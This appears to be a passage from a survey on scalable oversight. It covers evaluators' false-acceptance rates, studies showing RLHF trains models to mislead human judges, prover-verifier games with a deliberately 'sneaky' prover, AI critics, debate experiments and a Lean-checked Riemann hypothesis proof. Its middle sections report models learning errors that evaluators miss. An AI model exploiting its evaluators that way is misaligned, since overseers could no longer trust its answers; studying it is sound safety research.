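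Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy partly explains why participants in a study by Bowman and colleagues outperformed both unassisted people and the model alone. On a test of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5 compared with 5.6). That fits the strategy, but people may also have talked longer about harder questions. On a reading test, where participants could not rely on prior knowledge, conversation length was not clearly related to accuracy.

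Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any oversight protocol with open consultancy, in which people see the model's preferred answer and its argument for it. Experiments with full debates have often used a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time, so someone who always defers to it scores 50%.

### How far the results extend

Recchia and colleagues stress that their null results are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. They tested two simple protocols on two-choice questions, with non-experts and research suggestions of middling quality. They did not test multi-round debates, and they think confirmation bias might be weaker among experts. Both models are also old. A newer model would make fewer errors on such questions, but the remaining errors could be harder to find.

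Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment directly. In the closest later study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), non-experts saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, with explanations, but only for questions on which the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance. Across the full set of questions, the best way of combining separate human and model answers scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the model alone.

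Two other studies had better results. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly. Choosing the correct answer whenever one of a team's AIs gave it would have scored about 75%. People gave an answer that differed from both AI answers only 7.7% of the time. They may have succeeded partly by knowing some answers themselves, as in the strategy above. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked the legal requirements for ruling against a defendant who had not responded to a lawsuit. With AI recommendations, they generally did better than unassisted people or the AI alone, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

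The kind of evidence people receive may explain some of these differences. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking AI-generated answers against a document. People shown relevant passages judged the answers about as well as those given the full text, and faster. People shown a model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also fast, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes.

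## Models trained to win human approval or to be easy to check

A model's developers may score many thousands of its answers during training, and each score makes similar answers more or less likely. If the score depends on people's approval, the model isn't penalized for errors that people miss. Students, by contrast, have little chance to learn which mistakes their markers overlook, because they hand in a proof, get a mark and move on. Muddled notation also often gives their errors away.

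In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

### How approval selects errors

An invented example shows how this can change the mix of remaining errors. A model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are correct, 25 contain an obvious error and 25 contain a subtle one. Evaluators accept 90% of the correct answers, 20% of those with an obvious error and 80% of those with a subtle one. Suppose that after one round of training, the model produces the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as they appeared among the accepted answers.

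| | Before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 64 |
| Answers with an obvious error | 25 | 7 |
| Answers with a subtle error | 25 | 29 |
| False acceptance rate | 50% | 68% |
| Flawed share of accepted answers | 36% | 30% |

The evaluators are as skilled as before, but their false acceptance rate has risen because most of the remaining errors are of the kind they tend to miss. The training has still helped, since more answers are correct and fewer of the accepted ones are flawed. The false acceptance rate can therefore rise without the model becoming less reliable. Because training can raise this rate, one measured on students' proofs or another model's answers may be much too low for the trained model.

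The effect depends on evaluators making consistent mistakes, because random ones mostly make the feedback less informative. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped some of people's stated preferences between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. This gives reason to doubt that people hold such preferences firmly, but it does not show that they favour one kind of error over another.

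Other evidence does point to a consistent bias. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI could correct that fault because people noticed it, but invented references are harder to notice. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check an answer's references to tell whether it is sourced or only looks sourced, and that collecting preferences usually leaves out this laborious step.

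### Evaluators before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF changed the errors that people missed. The two models it tested had about seven billion parameters each, which was small even then. One answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote Python programs.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage but had only three minutes. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and reading one in full would take roughly 15 minutes. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on inputs they chose. To establish which answers were correct in the reading task,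 the researchers used an answer key written by people who had no time limit. For the programs, they used an average of 34 tests per problem.

The researchers hired 45 evaluators for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then screened out those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. The rest earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

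For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had typically tried two or three simple tests. This reward approximated evaluators' judgments well. It correlated with their verdicts (0.59) nearly as well as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and better than a program's actual correctness did (0.49).

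Correctness hardly changed after training, but the evaluators' verdicts did:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase.

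The other two columns indicate which kind of mistake became more common. Both kinds raise the error rate, but false acceptances raise approval while false rejections lower it. If correctness stayed the same, false acceptances rose by about 11, 8 and 14 per 100 answers in the three rows. False rejections rose by about 5 per 100 in the first row and barely changed in the other two. The researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection, which may help explain why evaluators choosing between two answers had an error rate of 58.5%, worse than chance.

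The evaluators tried at least as hard after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for most evaluators (71% in the first row, 76% in the second and 90% in the third), so the increase was not due to a few gullible people.

The evaluators' usual checks worked less well after training. Before training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, and arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves. Both signs of error became rarer afterward. One evaluator ran four tests on a program, saw it pass them all and was 100% confident that it was correct, although it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. Some of Weber's mathematicians also accepted steps after trying a few examples, but no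 one had selected those steps for passing such checks.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness improved and false acceptances rose far less than with the reward that imitated human judgment. This suggests that that reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem.

### Was this ordinary training?

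*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) disputes Wen and colleagues' description of their training as standard practice, based on an examination of the code. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short during training that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have determined the answer from what was left. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the resulting model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

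They then gave both models the full passages, using the general reward. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed around 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from the full text.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators also cannot check everything. That is a reasonable defence of a reward model that never sees the passage, but a weaker one for hiding most of the passage from the answering model, since a developer would normally want that model to have the text.

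Evaluators did accept many more wrong answers from the trained models, and the criticism does not change that result. It does undermine the inference that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect, or one as large. Chandna and colleagues still think the risk is plausible but expect that the faults inflated its reported size.

Their corrected run doesn't show how often evaluators would accept wrong answers, because they did not repeat the human study. At 72% accuracy, 28 answers in 100 are still wrong, and evaluators might find those easier or harder to catch than before. Even if evaluators accepted 70% of them, only about 20 answers in 100 would be both wrong and accepted. In the original study, that figure was roughly 22 before training and 35 after.

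The programming result has fewer known problems. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Nobody has rerun the experiment with these problems fixed. The reward was also deliberately as lenient as a hurried evaluator would be. A developer who can run 34 tests has little reason to reward a program for passing two, so the result is more relevant to work that has no such tests and gets only a quick human check.

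### Training only for correct answers

An obvious remedy is to reward only correct answers instead of approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects people's ability to check a model's solutions. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems with known numerical answers.

Contractors then judged whether solutions were correct, with at most 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The main experiment had 75 contractors, and the researchers excluded the results of four who did no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgments, balanced between correct and incorrect solutions.

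As training continued, the model solved more problems, but the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The solutions grew longer, working through each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking would be most useful.

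Some of this fall may come from the scoring. The researchers asked contractors to assess whether the whole solution was valid, but appear to have classed a solution as correct if its final answer was right. A contractor who rejected a flawed argument that ended in the right number would then have been marked wrong. The slower judgments are still good evidence that the solutions had become harder to follow.

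### Training a model to be easy to check

Kirchner and colleagues proposed a different method, which they call checkability training. It involves a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it gets a high reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that the verifier finds convincing.

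The next verifier then trains on a mixture that includes the new solutions. Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions would all be correct, and the verifier would accept every one of them and reject every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind. Its false rejection and false acceptance rates would then both be zero. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has a suitable equilibrium exactly when such a verifier and helpful prover exist, but the proof assumes idealised players. People are not ideal verifiers, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person may misjudge even a check the protocol prescribes.

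The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those written before any of this training, although the model now solved many more problems. Training for correctness alone, by contrast, had made solutions harder to check.

The contractors did worse on the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds, which suggests that errors hard for a small model to find are often hard for people too. However, this result comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected it. In the same pilot, they tested a version that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, not separately for being right. The contractors' accuracy did not change significantly.

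The method also depended on the gap between the two models. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and solutions became hard to follow when it was as large as the prover. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. If the pattern is real, a model standing in for a human evaluator must be neither too weak nor too close in power to the model it checks.

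### The cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost in exchange for easier checking a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy at 60% after checkability training, compared with 80% after training for correctness alone. The model trained for checkability therefore gives twice as many wrong answers, 40 per 100 instead of 20. Fewer of them would get past an evaluator only if the evaluator's false acceptance rate were less than half what it is for the other model.

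Kirchner and colleagues suspected that much of this loss of accuracy was avoidable, because their model had to find the answer and explain it clearly in the same text. Kim and Lee separated the two tasks by training one model to solve problems and another, a "translator", to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. On a test of 1,024 problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%, while a model trained in much the same way as Kirchner's scored 22.3%.

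Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people could judge them better. This matters because the translator almost always keeps the solver's answer, right or wrong, so about 43% of its solutions end in a wrong answer. Clearer writing might help people find the error or make the wrong answer more believable.

### What remains unknown about current models

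No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated either human experiment with a current model. Both experiments used models from 2023 or 2024, short time limits and tasks that are easy for today's models. They show that training can change how often people miss errors, but they aren't enough to estimate the rate for today's systems.

Developers now also train models to reason on problems whose answers a program can check. This removes human approval from part of the process but does not guarantee sound arguments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a reward model scores each step of a solution, every step can look plausible while the derivation as a whole is invalid. The book gives no figure for how often people miss such errors.

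Training models to win human approval might help explain the single, confident false claims that Schmitt and colleagues found in model-written proofs. But more capable models would probably make fewer errors per proof anyway, so this finding does not show which kind of training is responsible.

### Persuasion is a different measure

Current models have done very well in experiments on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for policy positions in text conversations. The AI systems moved listeners' agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. When the researchers limited an AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

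The score measures opinion change and can't be read as a false acceptance rate, because a contested policy has no agreed correct answer. Someone who changes their mind may have accepted a bad argument or learned something true, and both move the score in the same way. A person can also miss a false claim without changing their opinion. The unrestricted AI's replies may still be harder to evaluate because there is more to check, with 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. To measure missed errors, researchers would have to establish which claims in the conversations were false and ask participants to identify them.

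## Evaluators helped by machine critiques and debates

An evaluator who can't find an error unaided may still recognise it once someone points it out. In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a user wants a program that opens files only from the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's program tests whether the file's path starts with those characters, which looks reasonable. A critique (a text that points to alleged errors) notes that another folder could have a similar name. This is easy to confirm, because the path "/safedir2/notes.txt" also starts with "/safedir" and would pass the test.

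### Finding an error and confirming one

Argument 6, the flawed proof about primes, shows why confirming an error can be much easier than finding it. An unaided reader has to test every line without knowing whether any is false, while a reader given the critique "line 5 fails for the number 9" only has to factor 9.

Some objections are harder to confirm, such as an alleged false citation, which can take a lot of work to check. Dismissing a mistaken objection can be harder still. If a critic wrongly doubts line 4 of argument 6, the reader has to supply the missing warrant to show that the line is sound. No short critique can show that an argument is free of errors, so when a critic reports none, readers should trust that result only as far as the critic has reliably found errors in the past.

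Suppose an evaluator working alone finds a share f of flaws. A critic points out a share c of the flaws that the evaluator would have missed, and the evaluator confirms a share v of those. The false acceptance rate falls from 1 − f to

(1 − f)(1 − cv).

Suppose an evaluator working alone notices the flaw in 30% of flawed arguments and accepts the other 70%. If a critic points out the flaw in 60% of the arguments the evaluator would have wrongly accepted, and the evaluator believes the critic 90% of the time, the share of flawed arguments accepted falls to 32%. But the critic may also object to sound arguments. If it objects to 40% of the sound arguments the evaluator would otherwise accept, and the evaluator believes a quarter of these objections, the evaluator will wrongly reject 10% of those arguments. Critiques can therefore change both error rates, but most experiments have measured only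 false acceptances.

### Planted flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked paid workers to criticise short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some workers saw up to eight critiques written by a language model. The researchers had asked the writers of some summaries to include a hard-to-detect flaw and record what it was.

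Workers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The true gain could be anywhere from about 4 to 32 percentage points. If the workers searched equally hard in both conditions, the critiques helped them find about a quarter of the flaws they would otherwise have missed.

The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the workers' other objections were valid. The valid share was nearly the same with critiques (71%) as without (73%), but workers with critiques raised more objections. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Every summary had a planted flaw, so the test did not measure how often critiques would lead people to reject a sound summary.

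Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could detect flawed answers with how well they could explain the flaws. They found no clear sign that the explanations were catching up as models grew larger. A model may therefore have information about an error that never reaches the evaluator.

### Planted bugs in programs

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to review programs that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and recorded each one. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that a critic model missed in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this.

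Other contractors then reviewed the programs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, but both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also invented ones, and the models did invent more bugs than the contractors.

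In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's review and could delete, edit or add comments. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added them, which suggests they contributed more by checking the model's objections than by finding bugs it missed.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted a problem that CriticGPT had invented.

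### Where experts still match or beat models

Both of those studies used models far weaker than today's. A more recent comparison comes from Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of long solutions in which experts have marked the errors. The researchers tested whether human experts and eight AI models could identify the specific error in a flawed solution, not merely reject it. The table shows how often they succeeded where the comparison was with human experts:

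| Material | Human experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical questions | 34% | 80% |
| Sentences about law | 59% | 82% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 60% | 77% |
| Such arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasoning | 26% | 40% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Sentences about surgery | 85% | 82% |

On Lojban, the invented language, only OpenAI's o3 matched the expert, and the other models did significantly worse. On surgery, a majority vote of three clinicians scored slightly higher than the best model, but the clinicians' score is based on only 39 flawed sentences, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The newest models tested date from 2025, and current ones may have overtaken the experts in both subjects.

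The medical result is the most worrying for human oversight. The longer version of *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that the clinician rejected only 44% of the flawed answers and named the right error in 34%, so nearly a quarter of the correct rejections were apparently for some other reason. However, the study tested one clinician on questions chosen to be difficult, while several clinicians had helped establish the right answers. The table also favours the models slightly, because it shows the best of eight.

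Experts and models both did worst on arguments that reached the right conclusion for bad reasons. A wrong conclusion prompts readers to look for an error, and these arguments lacked that clue. Recchia and colleagues note that the experts often disagreed about these arguments, so the low scores may partly reflect ambiguity about what counts as the error.

### Machines that check whole proofs

Model-written proofs often have true conclusions, so a checker has to follow the reasoning. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The models averaged between 77% and 88%, while a checker that accepted every proof would score 50%.

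Results depended heavily on the instructions. When told to check each proof strictly, step by step, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many sound ones. These instructions reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27 percentage points. A strict checker could therefore give an evaluator too many mistaken objections to handle.

The models typically accepted flawed proofs in one of two ways. Sometimes a model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. At other times it supplied a missing justification itself without mentioning the gap, much as some mathematicians try to justify a doubtful step in a colleague's proof. One of the instructions that Naik and colleagues developed uses this second tendency by having the model repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was substantial.

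They also found that different instructions helped catch different errors. At least one of twelve instructions led an open-source model to the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, while the model found the error in only 108 with the strictest instruction alone. The figure of 137 is optimistic because the researchers developed the instructions on those same proofs. Individual instructions also led the model to reject up to 37% of sound proofs. For their final checker, the researchers revised the set and required at least eight of twelve votes to accept a proof.

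Barkallah and colleagues instead have a model rewrite each proof as small modules, each stating its premises, its conclusion and the reasoning between them. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. In one olympiad proof, one module established that a set could not contain both d and −d. A later module used this as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 is a counterexample. A reader might miss the change in continuous prose, but the modular version puts the two statements side by side.

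On competition proofs, this modular method and a model that read the whole proof each found about 90% of the errors, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. On research papers, it found clearly more of the known errors. The rewriting step carries a risk, because a model that repairs a gap while rewriting would then check a better proof than the one it was given. Barkallah and colleagues reduce this risk by having a model compare the two versions.

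They also run the check up to eight times and count a step as wrong if any run flags it. Repetition catches more errors but increases false alarms. If each run independently caught 60% of flawed proofs and wrongly rejected 5% of sound ones, eight runs would catch 99.9% of the flawed proofs but reject 34% of the sound ones. Runs of the same model miss some of the same errors, so the real gain in detection would be smaller.

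Machine graders can also give too much credit to proofs that only look complete. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues built ProofGrader, which scores proofs from 0 to 7 using a reference solution and a marking scheme. Its scores differed from experts' scores by less than a point on average. But the researchers found that some of its larger errors came from rewarding proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even though their central claims were false.

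The choice of grader also affects the scores. Given the same reference material, a grader based on Google's Gemini overscored Gemini's own proofs by 1.4 points on average but showed almost no average bias on proofs by o3. Ma and colleagues did not find that the o3 grader favoured o3's proofs in this way. Still, using a model to check the work of another copy of itself may inflate the scores.

### Twenty-nine alleged errors in proofs from Euclid

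A person who receives a machine's objections still has to decide which are right. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a small test of this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proofs of each of the 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, and an AI checker flagged 29 of the 1,395 proofs as flawed. Two people with mathematical training read each flagged proof along with the checker's explanation, and upheld 26 of the objections.

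The other three objections concerned two propositions about square numbers. The standard English edition also proves the corresponding facts about cubes, and the checker had treated the lack of cubes in the AI proofs as a missing case. The reviewers saw that the propositions mention only squares, so they could correct the mistake without finding a new argument.

Reviewers upheld 90% of the checker's objections, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the errors it found. Its rules were to presume that a proof was valid and to pass borderline cases, which should produce few false alarms but more misses. It also passed 64 proofs without examining their logic, because they cited exactly the same earlier results as the human proofs.

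The reviewers also read 18 of the 371 proofs that took a different route from the human one, and judged all 18 valid. By the formula for a perfect record, up to 15% of the 371 could still be flawed, which is more than 50 proofs. Both reviewers were among the paper's authors, and they read the checker's explanation before giving their own verdict. They overruled three of its objections, so they did not simply defer to it, but a reviewer who hadn't seen the checker's opinion would have provided a more independent test.

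Machine critiques of other material contain more false alarms. According to *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2026), GPT-5 found 64% of the inconsistencies that experts had planted in long technical documents. GPT-5 also reported 196 inconsistencies in the original text of 50 research papers, and the researchers judged 136 (69%) to be real. An evaluator who accepted every report would have been wrong about 60 of them.

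### How a debate works

If an evaluator cannot tell whether an objection is right, another model could answer it. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), turns this exchange into a contest:

1. Two debaters receive the same question and defend opposing answers. In a debate about a proof, one could defend the proof and the other attack it.
2. Each debater presents an argument, often with quotations or other evidence.
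3. Each reads the other's argument and replies. There may be several rounds.
4. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the exchange and chooses a side.
5. If the debaters are models in training, the winner receives a reward.

Debate rests on the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it, so that honest arguments tend to win. In a debate about argument 6, the attacker could say that 9 is a counterexample to line 5. The defender would then have to name a prime factor of 9 with remainder 1, and there isn't one. The judge would only have to check that 9 = 3 × 3, and could ignore the other eight lines.

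The same protocol could mislead a judge about a sound proof. An attacker might object to a correct step because its warrant requires advanced mathematics. The defender could supply the warrant, but a judge who doesn't know the mathematics might be unable to tell which debater was right.

### Four experiments with human judges

Most experiments with human judges have used reading comprehension, not proofs. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed people one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. The arguments did not make people more accurate. One possible reason is that the debaters could not reply to each other.

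A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), therefore added counter-arguments. Ten professional writers wrote these and earned a bonus when a judge chose their side, or a larger bonus if that side was the wrong answer. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a larger group and had five minutes for each decision. They could look at the passage but usually had too little time to read it all. They always saw quotations the writers had selected, and in one of the two conditions they also saw the arguments.

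Judges answered 75% of the questions correctly without the arguments and 72% with both rounds of them. Judges could decline to answer, and the share of wrong answers rose from 17.5% without the arguments to 20.7% with them. When the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to decline if unsure, the share of wrong answers was about 13% in both conditions. None of the differences between the two conditions was statistically significant.

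Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their debaters were people who could read the full story, while the judges saw only the parts that the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate. They were right 74% of the time after consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. The human judges, who also could not read the story, were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw no arguments.

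In the most recent of the four comparisons, the experiment on law, medicine and Lojban, some participants read a model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. The experiment tested only one round of arguments, but it is the only comparison here in which the judges lacked expertise rather than access to a text.

| Experiment | What judges lacked | Comparison condition | Accuracy in comparison | Accuracy with opposing arguments |
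|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Time to read everything | Quotations without arguments | 75% | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | The story | One adviser, wrong half the time | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | No story and no arguments | 60% | 88% |
| Recchia and colleagues, one round | Expert knowledge | Questioning one model | 69% | 73% |

### Why the results differ

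In the two successful experiments, the debaters had information that the judges lacked but could have understood, and a well-chosen quotation gave the judges some of it. In the two-round experiment, the judges already had the quotations in the comparison condition, so the debate could add only interpretation. That difference alone could explain much of the disagreement between the studies.

An evaluator's lack of skill is harder to make up for in a debate. A layperson may be able to read the rule that settles a question of contract law but not understand how it applies. That may be why the arguments made no clear difference in the experiment on law, medicine and Lojban.

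Quotations are also useful only if the judge can trust and interpret them. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in a story, but not that it supports the debater's claim. One question in the two-round experiment was about an alien ship's main concern. Both sides quoted a line in which the ship says that its masters will be displeased if a passenger arrives damaged. One side took this to mean that the ship had to deliver its passengers to them unharmed. The other argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters, who would want their captives unharmed. The first side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This is true, but a judge would have to read the whole story to confirm it.

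The debaters' ability may matter too. *FindTheFlaws*, summarising earlier work, reports that judges became more accurate as the debating models became more capable. This is encouraging, because a more persuasive debater could also have made wrong answers more convincing. But the trend might not continue on harder questions, where debaters may be unable to explain the correct answer in terms the judge can follow. The human writers in the two-round experiment were not obviously weak, since reviewers rated their arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and rated those for the correct answer somewhat higher than those for the wrong one.

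The measured benefit of debate depends on what it is compared with. Khan and colleagues' 28-point gain is over people who were nearly guessing. Michael and colleagues used a stronger baseline, judges helped by an adviser, but that adviser was wrong half the time, much more often than a good model would be. Those judges' observed average of 74% would result if, for example, they were right 90% of the time when the adviser was right and 58% when it was wrong. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, the same judges would score 87%, more than the 84% they achieved with debate, and accepting every answer from that adviser would score 90%.

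All four experiments measured whether judges chose the correct answer, not whether they recognised which arguments were flawed. In the successful experiments, judges were helped most by quotations from text they could not read themselves. Debates about proofs would lack this advantage, because the judge can already read every line. The nearest equivalent is a claim that the judge can check by calculation, such as one about the factors of 9. When a dispute is about whether an unfamiliar theorem applies, the debaters may have no such claim to offer.

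## A proof too long to read: the Riemann hypothesis in Lean

Unlike the judge of a debate, people validating a formal proof don't have to decide disputed steps. A program checks every step, and they only have to judge what the proof proves. The most prominent test of this arrangement came in November 2026, with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could read in full.

Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input and encodes the distribution of the primes. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and according to the hypothesis every other zero has real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis implies the best possible bound on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

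### From a four-page note to a joint statement

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's language model. He published no paper because, he said, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Instead he released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year, a person would need about 24 years to finish.

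Other mathematicians began checking the proof the same day. Sutherland (2026), at MIT, logged the time and result of each check in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, recorded a separate set of checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. In the table, the kernel is the small program in Lean that checks proofs, and nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean are alternatives to it. Times are in UTC.

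| When | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November, 16:43 | Sutherland | All files compile without errors |
| 20 November, about 18:17 | Sutherland | Lean's kernel accepts every file |
| 20 November, 19:05 | Sutherland | nanoda accepts the whole proof |
| 20 November, 21:19 | Sutherland | con-leche accepts the proof and confirms what it proves |
| 20 November, about 21:55 | Sutherland | lean4lean accepts every file |
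| 21 November | Rubinstein | A new compilation, Lean's kernel and nanoda find no errors |
| 21 November | Lean and Mathlib communities | Joint statement that the proof is correct |

Neither lean4lean nor con-leche rejected a step, though some runs failed at first. Five files exceeded lean4lean's step limit until Sutherland raised it. The version of con-leche that came with Lean could not process one definition, so he used a newer one.

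The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib, both endorsed this statement. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.

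On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about five weeks, and code this dense surely needs more time than that. Rubinstein reports that Lean's kernel and all the alternative checkers that come with Lean accepted this version too. He has also drafted a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language with three AI systems. The guide's 22 November draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other claims, none of which it proves outright.

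### How the kernel checks a step

People who use Lean rarely write out every logical step. They write commands, such as one to simplify an equation or apply a known theorem, and Lean expands these into a complete proof. The software that does this is large and has bugs, and an AI may have written the commands, but neither matters as long as the kernel checks the expanded proof.

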